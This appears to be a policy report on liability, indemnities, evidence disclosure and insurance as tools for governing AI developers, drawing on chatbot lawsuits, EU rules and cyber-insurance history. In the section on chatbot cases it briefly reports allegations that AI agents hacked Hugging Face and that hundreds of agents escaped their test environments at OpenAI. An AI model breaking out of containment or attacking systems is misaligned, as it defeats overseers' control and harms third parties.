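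Anthropic began offering customers its indemnity around the end of 2023, after it had downloaded books from pirate sites and before the lawsuit. The indemnity protected customers, but they could not have learned about the downloads from it, because Anthropic could have made the same promise if it had bought every book. The facts came out because authors sued Anthropic directly and a court required it to produce evidence.

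The payments depended on that evidence. A book was eligible only if it appeared in the collections Anthropic had downloaded and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Without a list of the files, nobody could have worked out whom to pay. As the economic theory predicts, liability gave Anthropic and its rivals a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them, but only once outsiders had seen something of the training data.

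The settlement covers only Anthropic's past conduct, so a novelist who wants to know whether a newer model was trained on her books must find out some other way. Authors whose books Anthropic bought and scanned received nothing for those copies. The settlement also did not resolve claims over the models' output. An indemnity helps an author only when a customer publishes output that copies her work and could not otherwise afford to compensate her. She can discover that kind of copying by reading the output, but she usually can't discover copying in training that way.

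### What an indemnified customer still needs to know

The pharmacy chain has little reason to examine the training data if its only concern is who pays a copyright judgment. Searching such an enormous collection of text would cost the chain more than it would cost the developer, and even a thorough search would not stop a publisher from suing. For this purpose, the indemnity substitutes for information about the training data, as long as the chain meets the indemnity's conditions and the developer stays solvent.

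The chain may still lose the model. If OpenAI believes an infringement claim is likely, it can buy a licence, or change or replace the service. If none of these is practicable, it can end the contract and refund any prepaid fees for unused services. A chain that had spent a year building its website around the model would have to rebuild it at its own expense. To judge how likely that is, the chain would need to know how much of the model depends on disputed material. The risk may be modest, since the authors' settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not the models, though a future court could order something harsher.

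Other questions about training data have nothing to do with intellectual property. If the model repeated a patient's records from its training data in a leaflet, the patient's complaint would be about privacy, which these indemnities don't cover. A promise to pay copyright claims also wouldn't help the chain find out whether the training data included the questions from a pharmacy exam that the model passed.

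Developers could answer some of these questions in confidence. OpenAI's agreement with business customers entitles them to request a copy of its latest independent security audits once a year, which they must keep confidential. The agreement provides no comparable report on where the training data came from.

### Open models and the case of IBM

Companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download generally offer no indemnity with them. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that disclaims all warranties and liability. Meta's licence for Llama 4 also disclaims warranties, and it requires users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use of the model. Downloaders can test how readily a model reproduces known books, but because so little is disclosed about the training data, they have neither an indemnity nor most of the information that might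 substitute for one.

Google's list of indemnified services includes Gemini, which runs on Google's machines, but not Gemma, the family of models whose weights Google publishes. The difference probably has more to do with payment and control than with the quality of the training data. Google earns money from each use of Gemini and can add a filter when a problem appears, but it can do neither with a downloaded copy of Gemma.

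Customers can lose cover by switching models. According to SAMexpert's June 2026 edition, a company that connects an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, loses the copyright commitment for that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards.

IBM comes closest to offering model weights, data disclosure and an indemnity together. It publishes the weights of its Granite models, and it earned full marks for data disclosure in the 2025 transparency index. It also indemnifies customers who use Granite on watsonx.ai, its paid platform, but the weights it offers for free under the Apache 2.0 licence come without the indemnity.

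IBM indemnifies its customers and also answers detailed questions about its data. It would gain little from answering them if an indemnity were all customers needed, which suggests that indemnity and disclosure are complements, at least for the cautious businesses IBM sells to. A company that has checked its data risks less money by promising to pay for infringement, and customers who can see the checks have more reason to believe it can keep that promise. But IBM is only one company, and its models are small and cheap compared with frontier models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell indemnified models to businesses while disclosing very little about their data, so many customers evidently accept the promise without the information.

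## Can injured people hold a developer liable without seeing inside the model?

The patient who took two medicines on a chatbot's advice knows what the chatbot told him and what happened to him. The company that made the model holds most of the other evidence he would need in a lawsuit against it.

### What a claimant must prove

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking too little care, and that the breach caused him damage that the law compensates. In a product liability claim, he must prove that the product was defective rather than that the developer was careless. The defect may be a manufacturing flaw, a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. Suits against chatbot makers mostly allege bad design and missing warnings.

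| Element | What the patient can show | What the developer's records may show |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | He relied on the chatbot for advice | Whether the developer knew that people used the model this way |
| Breach (negligence) | What other developers say they test | Which tests the developer ran or skipped, and the results |
| Defect (product liability) | The wrong answer | How often the model made this mistake, and what a safer design would have cost |
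| Causation | His conversation and medical records | Which version answered, and whether a fix would have changed the answer |
| Damage | Hospital bills and lost wages | Nothing he needs |

For design defects, product liability is close to negligence, even though it is often called strict. Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that influential guidance for American judges moved these claims to a "risk-utility" test in 1998. The court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, and the claimant usually has to point to a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. The patient might propose a filter that refers every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. To show that the filter was worth having, he would need to know how often the model got such questions wrong and how many good answers the filter would have blocked.

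California's rule is more favorable to claimants. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that manufacturers have most of the technical evidence. Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California.

Developers can also dispute that they owed any duty. A woman suing over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Whether OpenAI could have known depends partly on what its monitoring systems recorded about his conversations, which she cannot check without OpenAI's records.

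Breach is hard to prove even with good evidence. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that courts usually ask narrow questions about care. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects a developer that has run all the standard tests to escape liability when someone evades its safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Kierans and colleagues, who cite the case of the tugboat without a radio, are more hopeful. They think voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, could already influence court decisions.

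To prove causation, the patient must show both that the answer caused his injury, which his medical records may establish, and that the developer's carelessness or the defect caused the answer. Suppose the model gave 20 dangerous answers per thousand questions about drug combinations, and proper testing would have led to a fix that reduced this to 8. The fix would have prevented 60% of the dangerous answers, so it would more likely than not have prevented his, which is the usual standard in civil courts. If the fix would have reduced the number only to 12, preventing 40%, he would probably lose even though the developer was careless. He can't estimate these figures well by questioning the model, because the developer may have replaced the version that answered him.

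Unlike the patient, someone hurt by another person's use of a chatbot may not have access to the conversation. The estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son, who then killed himself, is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the full history.

Claimants may also have to work out which company to sue. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the law has not settled what the American company owes.

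### How a lawsuit opens a developer's files

Claimants in American courts don't need inside evidence to sue. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would make a valid claim. If they would, the case can move into discovery, where each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

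Discovery can reveal more than any developer now discloses voluntarily. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors who were suing it inspect its training data, in a secured room on a computer with no internet connection. But discovery covers only what is relevant to the claim, and it applies to claimants too. A family suing over a suicide may have to hand over medical records and private messages.

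The public usually sees little of the evidence that lawyers obtain. Under a typical protective order, a company can mark documents as confidential. Only people working on the case may then read them, and the other side must return or destroy them when the case ends. A lawyer who discovers that a developer released a model despite a failed safety test may therefore be unable to warn other families. Some of this secrecy is justified, because the files may contain trade secrets or strangers' conversations.

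Companies can also withhold communications with their lawyers, and they sometimes claim this attorney-client privilege too broadly. In the social media addiction litigation, a federal judge ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse," citing Instagram hats embroidered with the abbreviation for the privilege.

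A trial would make much of the evidence public, but defendants can avoid one by paying to settle. In January 2026, TikTok settled with a young woman hours before jury selection in the first social media addiction trial, a week after Snap had settled with her. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) describes Snap's deal as confidential and TikTok's terms as undisclosed. Such a deal may benefit both sides, because the claimant gets paid sooner and the company keeps its documents out of court, but everyone else loses the information. Some legislatures have tried to limit this secrecy, including Florida's, whose Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids court orders that conceal a public hazard.

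### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had taken his own life that February, and she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before and after starting the company.

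The defendants asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Treating the app as a service would also have helped them, because strict product liability generally applies only to products. Futurism noted that technology companies generally prefer to call what they make a service. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was speech.

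The case was due to go to trial in November 2026, but the parties settled in January. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Dawn noted that the parties did not disclose the terms and that the agreements still needed court approval. By then, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, perhaps partly because of the lawsuits. But because the families settled, outsiders have no trial record of what the company had known about the danger.

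Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and acted as his suicide coach. OpenAI denied causing his death, arguing that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI filed his conversations under seal because they were sensitive.

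On 3 February 2026, a judge ordered the coordination of twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines' (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had argued that a joint proceeding would avoid repeated work, since they expected discovery to involve terabytes of data. But the order also paused every case until a trial judge took over, and barred the parties from asking the court to settle discovery disputes in the meantime.

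Six months later, the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, was still organizing the plaintiffs' lawyers. In August he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then the litigation also named Microsoft as a defendant. A related case has continued in federal court, where another judge in April 2026 let the estate of the Connecticut man who killed his mother pursue its own suit because the state case brought by his mother's estate might not resolve the federal one, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

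State governments have since taken a different approach, mainly accusing OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

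A state suing over misleading statements has to show that the statements were misleading, so OpenAI's own test results could be important evidence. The state usually doesn't have to prove that a particular answer caused a particular injury. Such suits could give developers another reason to publish less about safety.

The plaintiffs have so far built their public case against OpenAI mostly from material they could get without discovery. The Raines had their son's conversations. They also compared successive versions of OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, and alleged that the company had loosened the rules on suicide before their son died. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states rely on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Little from OpenAI's internal files seems to have become public through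 these injury suits, although the plaintiffs' lawyers may have seen more. In the authors' case against Anthropic, by contrast, the judge described the pirated downloads in a public ruling before the parties settled.

The agents' conduct has also led four nonprofits to seek an injunction rather than damages. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a California court in November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The nonprofits allege that hundreds of agents escaped from their test environments at OpenAI in July and that the company took days to notice. An injunction could prevent harm in a way that damages can't, but the plaintiffs still need evidence, and their opening account of the agents' break-ins relies on news reports.

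### Europe's answer to withheld evidence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for claimants to win when they can't see inside a product. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it took care, and its contracts cannot exclude that liability.

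Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for work. The patient could therefore claim for his month in hospital, but the pharmacy chain could not claim for its lost business.

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* notes that claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, and that manufacturers typically know far more about their products than claimants do. Articles 9 and 10 address this imbalance.

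Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can get a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The patient might present his conversation, his medical records and a pharmacist's statement that the advice was wrong. The court could then order the developer to hand over its tests on drug interactions. The court may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure. It can also protect trade secrets, so this disclosure need not reach the public either.

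Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it.

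The presumption that matters most for AI applies even when the developer has disclosed everything the court ordered. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or a causal link, he need only show that the defect or link is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a causal link that he could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. He does not have to explain the system to establish that difficulty.

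The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could be important for a frontier model that behaves in surprising ways. It depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than on what the developer knew, so a developer that skipped the relevant tests could not rely on its own ignorance.

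These rules take effect in each country only when it writes them into national law, and most have been slow. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), since updated, lists only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted such laws by August 2026. Another eight of the 27 member states, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills. The *PLD Implementation Tracker* describes the disclosure duties and presumptions as particularly challenging for German law. It records that a French member of parliament had asked the justice ministry when a bill would appear and had received no answer.

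If a country misses the deadline, its residents generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Older models are also left out, because the 1985 rules still apply to products placed on the market before the deadline. A developer that substantially modifies an older model may bring it under the new rules.

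A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have gone further by setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims, according to a Council of the EU document. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned it in early 2025. Someone who loses money or suffers discrimination because a company used AI carelessly must therefore rely mostly on national law, without these presumptions.

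### Would strict liability solve the problem?

If claimants cannot find out how careful a developer was, the law could stop requiring them to prove carelessness. Weil proposes treating frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American law calls such activities abnormally dangerous and makes those who carry them out pay for foreseeable harm resulting from that danger, however careful they were.

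Weil's main reason is that known precautions may not be good enough. Suppose a developer adopts every recognized safeguard and someone still uses its model to shut down a city's power grid. Under negligence, the developer would probably pay nothing, even though the responsible choice may have been to delay the release until better safeguards existed. Courts rarely examine that choice in negligence cases, but a developer that must pay for the harm regardless of fault has to consider it. Weil also argues that this liability would slow AI development only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down.

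Strict liability would spare the patient from investigating what the developer tested or should have tested. It would also make causation easier to prove, because he would have to show that the model's advice injured him, but not that a particular precaution would have changed the advice. Developers would still not be liable for harms they cause through long causal chains. In Weil's example, a company publishes information that helps its rivals catch up, which leads another company to rush out a dangerous model. The victims could sue the second company but not the first.

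In the abstract that Robinette reproduces, Geistfeld accepts that opacity makes fault hard to prove, but objects that strict liability would make people pay twice for the same insurance. Suppose a chatbot service has a million subscribers and its mistakes cause $20 million a year in medical bills, which the subscribers' health insurance already pays. If strict liability makes the developer cover these bills too, the developer will charge each subscriber about $20 more a year, on top of their health insurance premiums.

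This objection is strongest for a service's own customers and for injuries that health insurance covers. It is weaker for strangers, who don't pay the higher price, and for losses such as wages or a parent's grief. The duplication would also shrink if health insurers could recover their costs from the developer and charge lower premiums as a result.

Another objection is that users often choose to do the harm. A general-purpose model that can write an honest business letter can also write a fraudulent one, and the developer may be unable to tell the two apart. Ball's plan for private certification would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Weil replies to a similar argument about guns by observing that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. Kierans and colleagues point to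 nuclear power, where operators who failed to provide adequate security remain liable for harm by third parties. A similar rule for AI would preserve some liability for misuse, but that liability would again depend on how good the developer's safeguards were.

Ball would rather let developers and business customers divide the risks by contract, with terms that could include compensation for bystanders. But Ball thinks such a system would probably need minimum transparency requirements so that customers could judge what they were buying. These would cover training, reliability, security and test results. Ball also doubts that contracts could handle catastrophic risks.

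Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also bar contract terms that unfairly waive developers' liability, and require foreign developers to appoint a US agent whom claimants could serve with a lawsuit. The act would largely settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, but claimants would still need discovery to learn what a developer's tests had found.

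### When would a secretive developer open its files?

Article 10 lets a developer choose between handing over evidence and letting the court presume a defect. Its choice will depend on what the evidence shows. Suppose the patient claims €400,000, and the same model has hurt 500 people in the same way, most of whom don't know the cause. If the developer's files show that it tested drug interactions thoroughly and found few errors, it will want to produce them to defeat the claim. If they show that it knew about the fault and released the model anyway, disclosure could help the others sue too, bringing the total claimed to €200 million. The developer would probably rather refuse, or pay the patient more than €400,000 to settle.

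The presumption therefore encourages disclosure mainly from developers with good results. Grossman's argument about unlabelled boxes suggests that this would be enough if the court and everyone else knew when a developer had refused, because they would suspect the worst. But other patients may not hear about a refusal. The directive requires member states to publish final judgments by appeal courts, and a developer that settles early won't appear in one.

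For the patient himself, the presumption is a fairly good substitute for access, because he can be paid without learning why the model failed. But if the court applies the presumption because of complexity, perhaps nobody will learn why it failed, and the developer may not fix the fault that hurt him.

A presumption of defect may do more than ordinary discovery to encourage developers to test their models. Discovery can discourage testing because a developer's record of a known danger is often the claimant's best evidence. When a court presumes a defect, a developer without test results has little evidence to rebut that presumption, so developers have a reason to test thoroughly and keep the results. However, a court would see those results only after someone had been hurt.

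## Has insurance made firms safer, in cyber security and elsewhere?

An insurer can ask to see a developer's test results before anyone gets hurt, and refuse to sell a policy if the results look bad. It has a reason to read them carefully because it will pay for accidents. Some scholars therefore hope that insurers could act as private regulators, inspecting firms confidentially so that the public doesn't have to. The American government once hoped that insurers would do the same for cyber security, and they have now had more than twenty years to do so.

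### How an insurer could regulate a firm

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants $5 million of cover against claims over its chatbot's advice. The insurer can charge less if a pharmacist checks every answer about combining medicines, or it can make those checks a condition of cover. It can also send someone to test the chatbot each year. If the chain promises the checks and then drops them to save money, the insurer can refuse to pay a claim, though an injured customer may then go unpaid.

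Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it saves money on every accident it prevents, although fewer accidents might eventually reduce demand for insurance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) gives some historical examples. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, and car insurers later paid for crashworthiness ratings and lobbied for airbags. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, which matters much more to an insurer that covers the whole street than to the house's owner. Trout's 2025 article cites a study in which American drivers became 30% safer after they let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount.

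Moral hazard works against all this, and it grows with the policy limit. In a 2025 article, Trout tries to work out when insurers' efforts outweigh it. Trout's employer, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably gain if governments relied more on insurance, though Trout finished the research before joining and the company did not pay for it.

Trout starts from how careful a firm would be without insurance. Suppose a developer ought to spend $50 million a year on safety but spends only $20 million, because it is racing its rivals and could not pay for a disaster anyway. Insurance with no conditions might reduce that to $10 million. An insurer that insisted on good safeguards might raise it to $40 million, more than the developer spent without insurance. If the developer were already spending the right amount, an insurer could at best keep it there.

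Whether insurers try to make firms safer depends partly on how much they could lose. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer that covers a catastrophe also has to study it in advance, because learning from claims would be too expensive. The research on pollution insurance that Trout reviews fits this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made firms more careless, while cover for large spills and leaks seems to have reduced them.

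Insurers are worse at making firms safer when the harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, when criminals cause the losses, or when hiring lawyers is cheaper than preventing harm. Cyber insurance has the last two problems.

### Pricing without data

Cyber insurance grew largely because of a disclosure law. In 2002 California became the first American state to require companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. People who learned of thefts this way began to sue, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). In 2015 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, put the average breached company's legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying customers. Insurers sold policies to cover these costs.

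The law also gave insurers data on breaches. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that most early cyber policies covered only data breaches, because companies had to report those and could keep quiet about almost everything else. Companies rarely volunteered that they had been spied on or that their websites had been knocked offline, since the news could damage their reputations and invite lawsuits.

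In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security met with experts in Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which security measures worked and to offer discounts to companies that adopted them. They also expected insurers to keep up with attackers better than the government could, because insurers rewrite their policies every year while a regulation can take years to pass.

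Most cyber insurers assessed each customer's security by sending a long questionnaire. A company might truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even though some of its old accounts still need only a password. An expert inspection would reveal this, but inspections cost money and customers dislike intrusive questions. An insurer that insisted on an inspection could lose the customer to a rival that only sent a questionnaire.

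Most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry. Suppose a retailer pays $100,000 for cover and could spend $40,000 on better security to reduce its expected claims by $60,000. The improvement is worth making, but if the premium stays at $100,000, the insurer gains the $60,000 and the retailer is left with the $40,000 bill. The retailer will make the improvement only if it also prevents enough uninsured losses, such as lost customer trust.

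The lack of data hurt insurers in 2019 and 2020, when ransomware claims rose sharply. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The risk modelling firm CyberCube writes in *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) that claims climbed throughout 2019, but insurers as a group understood the damage only when they saw the year's accounts in early 2020. Loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, had risen by an average of 30 percentage points across the American industry. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, and later demanded more from them before granting cover.

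### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Some insurers were covering cyber attacks without having decided to, which is called silent cover. A factory's property policy might cover damage from any cause it does not exclude, and an insurer that wrote it with fires and floods in mind may never have considered malware. The insurer has therefore collected no premium for that risk.

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and destroyed their data. Western governments blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the total cost at roughly $10 billion, of which insurers bore about $3 billion. The American drug company Merck, which lost about 40,000 computers, claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies.

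Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from hostile or warlike action by a government. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge reasoned that a policyholder would take those words to mean conventional warfare, and that the insurers could have changed them once state cyberattacks became common. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

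In 2019 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, announced that its members' policies would have to state clearly whether they covered cyber losses. Since March 2023 it has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Schwarcz and Wolff note that many cyber insurers also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure. These exclusions protect insurers, but they weaken the case for insurers as regulators, because an insurer that excludes a type of attack has little reason to check whether its customers could withstand it.

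Silent cover also persists. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports a warning from the credit rating agency Moody's that cyber risk is gradually entering property and liability policies whose insurers never priced it.

### Lawyers and the missing reports

Insurers might at least have learned from the incidents they paid for. An investigator's report on how the attackers got in and which defences failed would give an insurer the information it needs to set conditions for its other policyholders. But the same report would help customers suing the breached company to show that it had been careless.

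In the United States, a company may be able to keep such a report out of court by having a lawyer hire the investigator. It can then argue that attorney-client privilege covers the findings, or that the investigator prepared them because a lawsuit was likely. Cyber insurers often supply the lawyer, since lawsuits were their largest cost in the early days. By 2020, outside lawyers directed 49% of the security firm CrowdStrike's investigations.

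Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about what happens after a breach. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, limit who in the company can see the findings, and increasingly ask for no final report. Lawyers also often refuse to give insurers anything in writing, because the company could lose its right to keep a document confidential by sharing it. So a lawyer supplied by an insurer may prevent that insurer from finding out which defence failed.

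In 2019, someone stole the personal data of 100 million customers of the bank Capital One, and a federal court later ordered the bank to give its investigators' report to the customers suing it. Lawyers responded by further restricting written reports, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), based partly on 69 interviews with experts, also found that cyber insurance puts lawyers in charge of technical investigators.

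### Did cyber insurance reduce the risk?

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers helped companies pay for incidents and avoid liability for them, but did little to make the companies' systems more secure. They expect the same from AI insurers. There is little data on the harm AI causes, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and few insurers have the skills to examine a model.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire. Cloud companies that already hold much of the information help with this. Insurers have also agreed on some protections to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. An insurer that can't work out the right discount for a protection can still refuse to cover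 companies that lack it.

Trout also points to loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%, and American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% in 2017, the year of NotPetya. Among insurers writing the most complex policies, even the worst hit rarely went above about 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two. Trout attributes the jump in loss ratios in 2020 and 2021 mainly to the pandemic, but that cannot be the whole explanation if CyberCube is right that ransomware claims were already rising in 2019.

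The loss ratios show that insurers can stay profitable, which Schwarcz and Wolff do not dispute. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $50 million in claims has a loss ratio of 50%. If attacks double and it doubles its premiums, it collects $200 million, pays $100 million and still has a loss ratio of 50%, although its customers have suffered twice the harm. The 2017 figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because Merck claimed under property policies and whatever its insurers paid did not count towards the cyber loss ratio.

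Trout accepts that insurers can price well overall while charging individual customers the wrong price, but argues that even crude prices can help. A developer whose premium rises with the number of people using its model has a reason to expand more slowly, even if the insurer can't tell how safe the model is. This might be useful in an industry racing to release products. But such a premium doesn't reward a developer for making its model safer than a rival's with as many users.

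Both sides want the law to require more disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff favour mandatory reporting of AI harms, and Trout calls transparency requirements and clearer liability the only real remedy for lawyers who hide evidence. Both sides welcomed California's 2025 law requiring large AI developers to report on their safeguards.

Breach notification laws gave insurers figures for one kind of incident. Trout credits the laws with pushing insurers and their customers towards preventing harm, because it became harder to hide. But customers typically learn from a notice that someone has taken their data, and little about which defence failed. The lawsuits that followed the notices also gave lawyers a reason to keep the cause secret.

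Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose keeping investigations of cyber incidents confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, but requiring the company to disclose specified evidence about what happened. For AI catastrophes, Trout prefers strict liability, which would leave developers less to gain from hiding signs of carelessness.

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government. In 2025 Schwarcz and Wolff expected reporting to begin in 2026. They think it could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't assumed that insurers would collect the data.

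### The fuel tanks of Michigan

It is hard to test whether cyber insurance prevents attacks, because companies that buy it may differ from those that don't. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines underground fuel tanks, where the effect of insurance is easier to test. Most of these tanks are at petrol stations. Steel tanks rust, and leaking fuel can contaminate drinking water.

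From the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to have $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide it, paid for mainly by a tax on fuel. Owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new fibreglass or decades-old bare steel. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

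Private insurers based premiums on risk. One large insurer's basic premiums in 2004 ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%, and in 1997 one insurer refused to cover unprotected steel tanks from 1975. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. On the study's assumptions, doing the work a year sooner cost about $2,700, so early replacement saved money overall. Owners in the other two states could not save on premiums this way.

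Yin and colleagues used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

| State | How owners got cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

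Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But they fell by about 1.5 more per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois. Across Michigan's roughly 26,000 sites, that meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or more than 3,000 over eight years. Each leak cost an average of $125,000 to clean up, so the state avoided about $400 million in costs.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout, where owners got rid of more of their old tanks. The other half came from sites that closed, which in Michigan had been more likely to leak, though the share of sites that closed was no larger than in Illinois.

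Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that Michigan's owners just reported fewer leaks to keep their premiums down. Owners who failed to report a leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day, buyers usually tested the soil before purchasing a site, and insurers could cancel the cover of an owner who had hidden a leak. A more serious limit is that the study compares private insurance with public insurance sold at a flat price, which encourages carelessness. It shows that owners were more careful when their premiums depended on risk than when cover was nearly free, but not that they were more careful than they would have been without insurance.

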